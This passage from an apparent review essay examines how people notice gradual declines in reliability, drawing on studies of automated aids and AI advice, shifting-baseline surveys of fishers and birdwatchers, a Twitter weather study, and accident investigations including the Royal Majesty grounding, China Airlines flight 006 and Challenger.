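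The cockpit failures lasted seconds or minutes, and each was a distinct fault. A decline in an AI system's accuracy is harder to judge, because the system was never perfect and any one error might have happened anyway. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far accuracy has to fall before people report it.

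Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In each of twelve scenarios, they first spent at least 60 trials learning the reliability of the aid, which was right either 75 or 90 percent of the time. During the next 100 trials, they checked each of its decisions and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought there had been a lasting decline in its reliability. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and missed scratches in others. Its reliability had dropped from the training level by 10 percentage points, by 5 or not at all. Any drop stayed the same size, so the experiment tested a step change rather than a drift.

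Tan and colleagues fitted a curve relating the size of the loss to the chance that someone had pressed the button. The intercepts and slopes they published give these chances for a typical participant:

| Trials so far | No loss, 75% start | No loss, 90% start | 5-point loss, 75% start | 5-point loss, 90% start | 10-point loss, 75% start | 10-point loss, 90% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 3% | 14% | 14% |
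| 60 | 14% | 4% | 40% | 28% | 73% | 79% |
| 100 | 31% | 9% | 68% | 55% | 91% | 94% |

The researchers used the same curves to calculate a threshold, the loss at which half of such participants would have reported a decline. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.52 points for the aid that started at 75 percent and 4.59 points for the one that started at 90 percent. After 20 trials, the thresholds were 18 and 16 points, but these are extrapolations because no loss in the experiment exceeded 10 points.

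The threshold of 2.52 points for the 75 percent aid mostly reflects how readily participants pressed the button, rather than how well they could detect a decline. By the end, 31 percent of typical participants had reported a decline in this aid when there was none. In 100 trials, a loss of 2.52 points adds two or three errors to an expected 25. Chance alone makes the number of errors vary with a standard deviation of 4.3, so nobody could reliably detect such a loss. For the 90 percent aid, the standard deviation is 3.0 errors, and the threshold of 4.59 points is about one and a half times as large.

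Counting a press within 100 trials as a "yes" allows sensitivity to be separated from criterion. For a 5-point loss, d′ is about 1.0 with the 75 percent aid and 1.5 with the 90 percent aid, and the criterion is about 0 with the 75 percent aid and 0.6 with the 90 percent aid. People were better at detecting a decline in the more reliable aid, probably because five extra errors per 100 trials stand out more against 10 than against 25. The threshold for that aid was higher only because people wanted more evidence before reporting anything. Tan and colleagues likewise suggest that people who expect high reliability tend to dismiss early errors as random. In their first analysis of the experiment, Tan, Xu and Ma found that people reported declines in the more reliable aid later but more accurately.

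Participants did about as well as anyone could. An ideal observer who knew the aid's original reliability exactly and counted errors over 100 trials would reach a d′ of 1.1 for the first aid and 1.5 for the second. An ideal observer who had to estimate the original reliability from 60 random training trials would reach only 0.7 and 1.0. Participants may have beaten these lower figures because the aid always started at one of only two reliability levels, which they could learn over twelve scenarios. All these figures assume that errors occurred at random. If the experimenters instead fixed the number of errors in advance, the task was easier and the participants' performance was less impressive.

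So most of the 5-point losses were probably missed because 100 trials provide too little evidence, not because of poor attention. Even the ideal observer who knows the original reliability would need about 400 trials with the 90 percent aid and about 700 with the 75 percent aid to reach a d′ of 3. A reviewer who relied only on the claims she checked herself would need to check about 670 at the new error rate, and remember the old rate exactly, to detect the insurer's rise from 4 to 6.6 percent errors.

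The conditions were also unusually good. Participants knew to look for a decline, one had occurred in two scenarios out of three, and they checked every output. They still differed widely in how readily they pressed the button. With no loss and the 75 percent aid, a participant one standard deviation readier than typical would have a 75 percent chance of making a false report, and one who was one standard deviation more cautious would have a 6 percent chance. This spread would bring the average false report rates across all participants closer to 37 and 17 percent than to the typical participant's 31 and 9 percent.

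If the aid had lost the same 5 points gradually over the 100 trials, a person counting errors would have seen, on average, only half as many extra ones.

### Deciding after a handful of observations

The inspectors had to see 60 training trials, but people who decide for themselves how long to look often stop much too early. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) found this in a virtual reality study, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*. Twenty students watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins with 25, 50 or 75 percent accuracy. They pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the robot was, and its reliability then rose, fell or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they were confident of the new level. Then they said whether the robot had become better, become worse or stayed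 the same.

| Change in reliability | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 25 points up or down | 48% |
| 50 points up or down | 67% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right 33 percent of the time. When the robot had not changed, students said it had nearly two-thirds of the time. They answered after a median of only five to seven objects. They also took about as long to notice a large change as a small one, which suggests they reacted to the first striking run of successes or failures, whatever had caused it. Students who watched longer tended to be right more often.

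Furuya and colleagues compare this with simple counting. When the robot improves from 50 to 75 percent, it sorts at least four of the next six objects correctly 83 percent of the time, so a person who took four or more successes as a sign of improvement should have been right that often. The students were right 50 percent of the time. The comparison is too hard on them, because a robot that stayed at 50 percent would also get at least four out of six 34 percent of the time, and the same rule would produce a false alarm. Six objects are too few to judge reliably. The students' main mistake was to stop there, since watching longer would only have taken more time.

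The robot had changed in two-thirds of the main trials, so the students had more reason to report changes than someone supervising a dependable system. But that supervisor would also judge poorly if she relied on half a dozen cases, because most of what she noticed would be temporary bad runs.

### What people believe about an aid that has changed

In the experiments behind Strickland and colleagues' model, 240 participants estimated how reliable an automated aid was at the time, which is a different task from pressing a button to report a decline. They classified ships on a map, saw the aid's advice and then learned whether it had been right. After each ship, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the next piece of advice was to be correct.

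The system's reliability changed without notice and stayed at each new level for at least 40 ships. In one experiment it fell from 90 to 75 percent for some people and rose from 60 to 75 percent for others. In another it alternated between 95 and 55 percent, and in a third it dropped from 90 to 70, 50 or 30 percent before recovering. People's average estimates of the reliability moved in the right direction, but lagged and never quite caught up. In the third experiment, the researchers told people that the system had been 90 percent reliable in the past, but people did not fully believe this, and their fitted starting estimates averaged between 77 and 84 percent.

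In the two-speed rule that fitted these judgments best, people report the slow estimate until the fast one differs from it by more than a threshold. In the group whose system started at 90 percent, the average weight on each new outcome was 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average threshold was 31 percentage points. Suppose both estimates start at 90 percent. One error lowers the fast estimate to 59 percent and the slow one to 87, a gap just below the threshold, so the person still reports the slow estimate. A second error in a row widens the gap past the threshold, and the person reports the fast estimate, now 38 percent. A correct answer then brings the gap back below the threshold, and the person returns to the slow estimate, now 85 percent.

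A person who learned like this would react strongly to pairs of errors, which happen by chance even in a good system. A slow decline would hardly affect the switching. If the system lost 10 points over 100 decisions, the slow estimate would end up about 3 points too high and the fast one would be almost exactly right on average, so the gap between them would be far below the threshold. The person would have a fairly good idea of the current reliability, but she couldn't tell from this rule that it used to be better.

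The rule describes people on average, but not every individual. For 26 to 61 percent of the people with a clear best-fitting model, depending on the condition, that model was a one-speed or two-speed delta rule. A model that weighted all past experience equally fitted poorly, because people gave too much weight to the latest outcome.

People can also keep following advice for a while after they know it has got worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which people chose a chess move, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their move. For one group, the suggestions were right 80 percent of the time in the first 20 trials and 20 percent in the last ten.

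| Trials | Good final moves |
|---|---|
| 11 to 20, before the drop | 70% |
| 21 to 25 | 21% |
| 26 to 30 | 33% |

The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the advice caused the decline in performance. For someone who learns the outcome, a wrong suggestion is four times as likely after a drop in accuracy like this one as before it. Three in a row are 64 times as likely, which is strong evidence of a drop. The group recovered somewhat within ten trials, but only 4 of the 48 people whose earlier performance was good enough to analyse got back to 90 percent of it. When accuracy declines gradually, the evidence builds more slowly, though the advice also does less damage at first.

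General suspicion of an AI's advice is a poor substitute for noticing its errors, as Liu's reanalysis of another experiment shows. People judged artworks with an AI that misled them in 5 of 24 cases. Those who did best on these 5 cases tended to do worse on the other 19, where the AI was right. They were probably reluctant to follow any advice, which reflects a different criterion for accepting it rather than better sensitivity to errors.

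### When nobody says whether the aid was right

The people classifying ships found out the right answer after every decision. Many users of AI systems don't get that feedback, and a drop in their trust ratings may have little to do with a drop in reliability. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing a gradual decline. In each of 300 trials, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with the help of an automated recommendation. For one group, the recommendations' accuracy fell from 100 percent to 50 percent, which is chance, in steps of 10 percentage points every 50 trials. For another group, it rose from 50 to 100 percent in the same steps. The researchers told everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not when or in which direction.

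Trust started high in the first group and fell as the aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving. Trust rose only in another group, whose aid started at 70 percent and improved. So at least part of the fall in the first group could reflect something other than people noticing the decline, such as growing tiredness with the task or the aid.

The researchers gave no feedback on the recommendations. *Most people don't trust automation*, a Dalhousie University blog post on this line of work, suggests that people who decide early that an aid is useless stop checking it, so they can't find out if it improves. The same would apply to people who decide early that an aid is excellent, if it then gets worse.

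Without feedback, the main clue is how often the aid agrees with one's own judgment. On a question with two possible answers, suppose a person is right with probability p and the aid with probability r, and that their errors are unrelated. Then:

agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

change in agreement = (2p − 1) × change in r

A person who is always right sees the aid's whole decline as disagreement. For someone who is right 70 percent of the time, agreement falls only 0.4 times as much as the aid's reliability (2p − 1, where p is the person's own accuracy). A fall in reliability from 90 to 80 percent therefore lowers agreement by only 4 points, from 66 to 62 percent. Agreement at this level also varies more by chance than the aid's true error count, so this person would need more than ten times as many cases to detect the decline as someone who knew the right answers. A person who is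 right half the time learns nothing about the aid's reliability from agreement. In practice, errors are often related, since people and machines find some of the same cases hard, and a person who sees the advice first may come to agree with it. Both make a decline harder to see.

An experiment with conversational AI fits this calculation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with an AI assistant. Each question had two possible answers, and an earlier group of students had answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Helpful assistants always argued for the right answer, and unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistants 67 percent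 of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without this feedback, the helpful assistants persuaded people 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful ones 48 percent.

Each assistant's overall quality stayed constant, so the study did not test whether people detect decline. But if people can't tell an assistant that is always wrong from one that is always right, they have little chance of noticing that one has gone from being right 90 percent of the time to 85 percent. Five conversations are very few, though, and people who knew the subject better would have been better able to judge the answers. Jones and colleagues also found that trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This resembles the inspectors' stricter criterion for an aid they had learned to regard as reliable.

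Trust can rise even after advice gets worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify geometric figures or decide whether images were real, using advice they believed came from an AI. In the middle phase, the advice was wrong much more often. Reported trust increased and distrust decreased after this decline, although Peters and Scharlau had expected people to notice it and report less trust. This happened whether or not people had been told to stay sceptical, and those who had been told to do so performed worse. Some of the increase may be a response to better advice in the final phase, but the ratings showed no sign of a lasting loss of confidence.

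In ordinary use, a software update that people expect to improve a system may also make it worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI system after an update made it perform worse.

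## Surveys and field data on what people take as normal

In a laboratory, a person's idea of normal can form and shift within an hour. Over years, people also leave, and their replacements never saw the earlier conditions. Most research on how this turnover changes what people take as normal comes from ecology, because people of different ages have watched fish and bird populations decline over decades.

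### Pauly's argument and how to test it

In a one-page essay published in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks that existed at the start of their careers as the baseline and measures later changes against it. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Scientists could therefore measure every decline during their careers correctly and still set their targets far too low.

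Pauly did not test his argument, but suggestive data already existed. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) cite a 1903 report by H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was steady or declining. He remarked on how evenly opinion changed from younger to older fishers.

Ecologists now distinguish two ways people lose track of a baseline. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know about earlier conditions because they never saw them and nobody told them. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw themselves and believe things have always been as they are now. Suppose a bay held 1,000 tonnes of cod forty years ago and holds 200 today, after a steady decline. The table shows what different fishers might believe.

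| | Stock forty years ago (tonnes) | Stock today (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| True figures | 1,000 | 200 |
| Generational amnesia (started fishing five years ago) | 300 | 200 |
| Personal amnesia (started forty years ago) | 200 | 200 |
| Anchoring (started forty years ago) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The newcomer assumes that the bay's stock was always what it was when she started, though she has forgotten nothing. The veteran with personal amnesia has forgotten a baseline he once knew, much like the delta-rule observer, who keeps no memory of earlier expectations. The anchored veteran remembers the old stock correctly but hasn't noticed that it is gone.

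An older person may also remember a decline that never happened, so in 2009 Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for demonstrating shifting baseline syndrome. The system must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. If people then agree about the present but differ by age or experience about the past, this is evidence of generational amnesia. If people of any age describe the present correctly but believe the past was the same, this is evidence of personal amnesia. In *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021), Jones credits Papworth's group with the first study to consider several social influences on the syndrome, such as age, experience and interest in birdwatching, but notes that it covered a small area and had only a short run of biological data. Few later studies have met the two conditions, mostly because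 long records are rare.

### Surveys of fishers, birdwatchers and city residents

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies that compared people of different ages or lengths of experience. Of the 77 comparisons, 64 showed a clear difference in one direction or the other. In 55 of these (86 percent), the older or more experienced people had the higher baseline or perceived more change. The pattern was strongest for depleted resources, mainly fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 comparisons.

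In a 2005 survey of three generations of fishers in the Gulf of California, the oldest generation knew five times as many species as the youngest and identified four times as many fishing sites as badly depleted. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishers at Arraial do Cabo, in Brazil, recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. The beginners were right that the shark was scarce, but they had no earlier catches to compare with, so they had no reason to look for a cause.

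Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, whatever its size or statistical significance, and they suspect that some studies that found no age difference were never published. Most of the studies also lacked detailed historical data to check people's memories against. In many studies, people were asked how much conditions had changed. A sixty-year-old who reports a bigger decline than a twenty-five-year-old may have lived through a bigger one, so both could be right. An age difference is therefore poor evidence that anyone failed to notice a change. This doesn't affect Pauly's argument, which requires only that the young don't know what came before them.

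A survey about British birds comes closer to meeting the two conditions. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 330 people in south-east England about ten species, such as the house sparrow, the goldfinch and the cuckoo. Participants ranked the species they recognised by how common they were locally, once for the present and once for the year the participant turned 18. The researchers compared each ranking with bird counts from the same county and year.

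People's agreement with the counts for the present did not depend on their age. Their agreement for the year they turned 18 rose by 0.007 per year of age, on a scale from −1 to 1, so someone 40 years older scored about 0.28 higher despite having to remember much further back. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence of generational amnesia.

However, participants had to recall birds from their own past. For a 25-year-old, that meant seven years earlier, so a poor answer doesn't show ignorance of the 1970s. Another possible explanation is that everyone, young or old, had the same traditional picture of which birds are common and gave it for both periods. All ages would then do equally well on the present, and older people would do better on the past because they turned 18 in years that the picture fits. Consistent with this, people's rankings generally agreed better with the counts for the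 past than with those for the present, and 37 of the 199 people who had lived in the region at both times gave the same ranking twice.

Four of those 199, or 2 percent, met the study's definition of personal amnesia, which required an unchanged ranking that perfectly matched the present counts. Someone who had forgotten the past but ranked two similar species in the wrong order would not qualify, so the true share could be higher.

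The participants also said whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same since they were 18, which is the closest the questions came to testing whether people notice slow change. Older people were no better at judging these trends than younger ones. People who recognised more species scored higher, but partly because each person's score was the total of their points across the species they recognised.

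Older people also gave some declining birds a higher priority for help. For the house sparrow, the odds of giving a higher priority rose by 3.6 percent with each year of age, so they were nearly three times as high for someone 30 years older. The effect was similar for the tree pipit but absent for the cuckoo, although all three are declining. It also appeared for the blue tit and the goldfinch, whose numbers had grown over the long term, so older people may simply have given higher scores to familiar birds.

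Age is often only a stand-in for how long someone has known a place. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by surveying 1,018 people about a new district of Harbin, in north-east China, where developers had replaced farmland and villages. The number of fish species in the river there fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. Knowledge of such changes depended on when people first came to know the area, and age made no significant difference. For each decade later that someone arrived, the paper's model predicts about 21 percent fewer correct answers about conditions before the development.

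Most respondents correctly judged how green space, water quality and fish species had changed, so long acquaintance with a place doesn't generally stop people from noticing slow change. They were worse at dating changes, and 48 percent chose the wrong year for the start of a wetland's restoration. Some people who had known the area before its recovery began reported only improvement, which Gao and colleagues class as personal amnesia. That label may be too harsh for those who arrived shortly before the recovery began, since conditions improved for most of their time there.

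People also did not always notice their surroundings in places they visited. One bank clerk had come to the district every day as a schoolgirl but noticed only the high-rise buildings going up outside her classroom window. In the survey, 32 percent said they paid little attention to nature during their visits.

### Whether expertise and records protect professionals

Pauly's claim was about professionals, yet few studies have tested it on them. In 2020 Jones interviewed 44 employees and volunteers who monitored or managed birds on English nature reserves. The main analysis used 36 of them, each paired with someone who worked on the same reserve. Participants estimated how many of each of six species lived on their reserve now, the most it could hold if staff managed it entirely for that species, and how many it should aim for. Three of the species had declined steeply across England, and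 one of these, the nightingale, had fallen by 93 percent since 1967. The other three species had increased.

If the syndrome affected these people, the more experienced member of each pair should have given higher maximums and targets for the declining birds, but there was no significant difference for any species. When participants ranked the six species by conservation priority, the effect of experience was consistent with the syndrome for only one, where rising numbers had come to seem normal. Jones concludes that any effect a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice.

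That conclusion is stronger than 18 pairs can support. A comparison of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The effect sizes that Jones judged small are also uncertain by nearly half a standard deviation either way. The result makes a large effect of experience unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Also, the question about the maximum was about what a reserve could support, which an ecologist can estimate from the habitat without remembering any birds.

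Two earlier studies also found no effect of experience. Among 54 experts on coral reefs in Florida, neither age nor hours spent diving affected the baseline they used. Only 17 percent preferred their own impressions to other data when making decisions, which suggests that records help. In the other study, about 60 percent of conservation practitioners judged the present condition of vegetation accurately, although most relied only on their own experience. However, people with personal amnesia can also judge present conditions accurately.

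Records may protect professionals, but none of these studies compared professionals who had records with similar ones who didn't. Colleagues on one reserve also talk to each other, which would remove differences between them even without records. Their agreement may not mean they are right, either. If a whole team relies on records that begin after most of a decline, newcomers and veterans will give the same answer, which will be too low, and comparing the two groups won't reveal the error.

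### Two billion tweets about the weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured what people chose to mention on Twitter, rather than what they said when a researcher asked them about the past, as in a survey. They collected all the tweets with a known location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, a total of 2.18 billion tweets from 12.8 million users.

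The researchers used a list of words to find tweets about the weather and counted them by county and week. They called a temperature remarkable if it raised the count, after controlling for the number of Twitter users, rain, humidity, cloud, the season and lasting differences between counties. Their fixed baseline for each county and week of the year was the average temperature from 1981 to 1990. Some places and seasons had since warmed far more than others, so the same departure from the baseline was new in some counties and familiar in others. The researchers compared such cases to estimate how the previous 15 years of weather affected how much people tweeted about the current week's weather.

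People commented more on unusually cold weeks in cold seasons and unusually hot weeks in hot, humid seasons. But in the cold weeks, a temperature 3 °C below the old average stopped drawing extra comment once a county had experienced it for more than five years in a row. Comment on unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The effect became weaker and much more uncertain when the researchers included drier places.

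From the cold weeks, Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline that people seemed to be using:

perceived normal = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

T₂ is the temperature in the same week two years earlier, T₃ the temperature three years earlier, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and are largest for years two to four. This rolling baseline has an average lag of less than five years, so under steady warming the weather would never seem warmer than normal by more than about five years' worth of warming. The researchers applied the formula to 40 simulations of the 21st century with high emissions. Despite the large total warming, 26 percent of years were cooler than people would expect. If yearly temperatures are normally distributed, this means years were on average about 0.64 standard deviations warmer than expected.

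People might comment less on unusual temperatures over time for two reasons. They might adapt, for example by buying air conditioners, so that the temperatures trouble them less. Or the temperatures might trouble them just as much but no longer surprise them, which the researchers call normalization. To tell which, the researchers measured mood by subtracting negative from positive language in tweets that did not mention the weather. Mood was worse in unusually cold weeks and in unusually hot, humid weeks, and it was still worse after five to ten years of such weather, long after the extra comment had stopped. They found no sign of adaptation, so they inferred normalization.

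The inference is reasonable, but weather affects more than mood. Residents might have adapted enough to protect their health or their work and still have disliked the cold. A small recovery in mood could also have gone undetected.

The silence is harder to interpret. People may post about whatever is new and stop once their friends have heard it, while still knowing that the weather is historically unusual. Weariness with the subject can't be the whole explanation, because people in counties that had recently warmed commented less on warm weather but more on cold weather. Their expectations seem to have shifted, but a preference for posting about anything that differs from recent years would produce the same pattern. Someone with that preference might still answer correctly if asked how the weather compared with the 1980s.

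Some evidence suggests that the shift affects more than posting. In an analysis the researchers describe as preliminary, belief in climate change was related to how far local temperatures were from the shifting baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s. News coverage could also have shaped what people found worth mentioning, although media organisations wrote less than 5 percent of the tweets in a sample.

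The researchers compared counties with different histories. They did not follow anyone's expectations for five or eight years, because the tweets cover less than three. Some of the people tweeting in 2015 must have lived elsewhere in 2008, so the 2-to-8-year baseline describes a county's population, including newcomers. Individual residents may remember more or less than that.

### Applying this to people who monitor a process

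Field data are the only direct evidence about periods as long as forty years, because no laboratory could keep participants that long or make their income depend on the fish stock they were watching. But field data are much less informative about detection. Nobody recorded when each fisher first thought the catch was falling, so detection delays can't be measured and compared with the best possible delay. The surveys also rarely included a place where nothing had changed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Without that rate, it is unclear whether an older fisher who reports many depleted sites is more sensitive to decline or just more willing to report it.

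The five years in the weather study are also hard to apply to other settings because, as with adaptation in the laboratory, the pace could depend on the number of observations or on the time that passes. The third week of January comes once a year, so five years of unusual cold in that week give people only five encounters with it. An overseer who checks a figure every morning makes five checks within a week, so she might get used to a new level in days if the number of observations sets the pace, or in years if elapsed time does.

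## Accident investigations in which a problem built up in view

Unlike surveys of fishers and birdwatchers, accident investigations can sometimes establish almost to the second when someone first noticed a change, because ships and aircraft record instrument readings and the crew often survive to answer questions. Investigators have also had years of memos and meeting records from organisations that knew about a problem before it killed anyone.

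### Checks that shared the same error

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by those estimates, so it no longer corrected for the wind, which was slowly pushing the ship westward.

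The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The error in the ship's assumed position had built up over about 33 hours. If it grew steadily, it grew by about half a nautical mile, or 950 metres, an hour.

When the receiver lost the signal, it chirped for one second. From then on, the letters SOL and DR appeared on its small screen in the chart room behind the main console, meaning that the receiver had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant but said they had not seen them. The master required them to plot the ship's position every hour, so they probably read coordinates off that screen about 30 times. Twelve years earlier, the psychologist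 Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The crew had several other ways to discover the error.

| Check | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| Position alarm, set to go off at a difference of 200 metres | It compared the receiver's dead reckoning with the autopilot's own, and both used the same speed and heading data |
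| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The officers took them from the same receiver |
| Map on the radar screen | It placed the ship where the receiver said it was |
| Buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane | An officer saw a different buoy on the radar, at about the time and place he expected the right one |
| Depth alarm | It was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |

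The position alarm had the same weakness as a rolling baseline, because its reference moved with the error. A comparison with the ship's true position would have shown an error of more than 200 metres after about a quarter of an hour. The ship also carried Loran-C, an older radio navigation system that normally agreed with GPS to within a mile near Bermuda. Comparing the two would have revealed the problem after two or three hours. If an insurer checked its AI's decisions with a second copy of the same model, that check would have the same weakness as the ship's position alarm.

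One officer testified that he compared the two systems at five and six o'clock on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The gap should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking. Investigators had good records of what the equipment did but much weaker evidence of what anyone looked at.

In the last two hours, the officer on watch received several signs that something was wrong. He could not find the next buoy but told the master he had seen it, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lane cannot normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing, because he trusted the map more than these signs.

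### Automatic control that hides a growing fault

The Royal Majesty's equipment never displayed the growing error. On China Airlines flight 006, a sign of the growing problem was in front of the pilots, but where they did not usually look.

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747-SP was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine failed to speed up with the others. About a minute and a half later, the engine stopped producing thrust. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it could oppose the pull only by turning the control wheel to the left. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the wheel positions from the flight recorder.

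| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, captain disconnects autopilot | 64° right |

The wings stayed almost level for two and a half minutes while the control wheel turned further and further. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Once the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled over within about a minute and fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries.

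The NTSB found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The captain was not holding the wheel and did not normally check it when scanning his instruments. The masking left him little time to respond, but his attitude indicator clearly showed the growing bank in the last 50 seconds. He missed this because he was concentrating on the adjacent airspeed indicator, which showed his speed falling.

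Bainbridge had described this danger two years before the accident. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against its effects, so that a trend becomes apparent only when it is already beyond control. For a fault that grows steadily, the idea can be written simply:

visible effect = max(0, size of fault − largest possible correction)

Suppose the insurer had a second program that corrected wrong settlements before staff re-checked them whenever the average rose above 40 a day, and that it could correct up to 20 a day. With a drift of one error a week, the average count would stay at 40 for 20 weeks before it began to rise, and until then no person or statistical method could detect the drift from the count. A chart of the number of corrections would show it, just as the angle of the control wheel would have shown the uneven thrust. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems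 monitor themselves for unusual movements of this kind. She also argued that they should fail obviously, rather than get gradually worse as people do.

People can also mask a problem by treating each symptom as it appears. Richard Cook, David Woods and John McDonald studied accidents and near misses in anaesthesia and used the term "going sour" for incidents in which performance slowly degrades. According to the encyclopedia article *Richard Cook (safety researcher)*, Cook considered these incidents more complex and harder to describe than sudden ones.

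*Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) describes a case that developed similarly. An elderly patient needed an urgent operation to remove a blood clot from an arm. The patient had too little fluid in the bloodstream, because very high blood sugar and a drug given earlier were causing fluid loss through urine. But the patient also had signs of heart failure, which often means too much fluid, and the anaesthetist seems to have assumed this. Blood pressure stayed at around 200/100, so the anaesthetist gave drugs to lower it. After the second drug, the upper figure fell to 90 within ten minutes, much further than intended. The patient survived, but tests later showed that a heart attack had occurred in the emergency room or the operating room.

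The anaesthetist noticed the high blood pressure and low oxygen level and treated both sensibly, but the fluid loss had no display of its own. Colleagues who reviewed the case thought the anaesthetist should have inserted a catheter to monitor the fluid loss.

### Damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch these rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that gas had damaged a ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. As damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

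The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the accident. She found a sequence of five steps that repeated itself over the years. The flight of February 1984 is a good example:

1. A sign of danger appears. Both boosters came back with eroded rings.
2. Someone officially acknowledges the risk. Thiokol filed a problem report.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing.
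4. Managers officially accept the risk. The problem record says that the damage is "not a constraint to future launches", and NASA's top-level review approved the next flight with some erosion expected.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely.

The shuttle's safe return then became part of the evidence at the next review. The original design called for no gas to reach the O-rings. That gave engineers a fixed baseline, but they came to compare new damage with the damage they had already accepted.

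Safe returns were weak evidence, however. If every flight had a 12 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number before Challenger's last. The damage was also becoming more common. Before launch, technicians tested the joints with compressed air, and they raised the pressure of this test twice. The Commission's list of flights gives these figures for the joints at the boosters' nozzles:

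| Test pressure (pounds per square inch) | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with damaged or heated rings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 5 |
| 200 | 8 | 7 |

Thiokol and NASA engineers suspected in 1984 that the leak test was blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. If they were right, the damage rose in two steps, each after a change NASA had made, rather than gradually. Comparing the rates of damage before and after each change would have been easier than looking for a gradual trend.

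According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, the Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan argued instead that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the joints were safe enough, and that their conduct looked deviant only to outsiders.

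The documents suggest that people's standards did not all shift together. Marshall engineers called the joint design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, and one of them was still disputing Thiokol's figures in 1984. Higher up, the Presidential Commission found that those who decided to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of the rings. Vaughan's idea therefore fits the people who had come to accept the damage, but not those who had never accepted it or had not heard about it.

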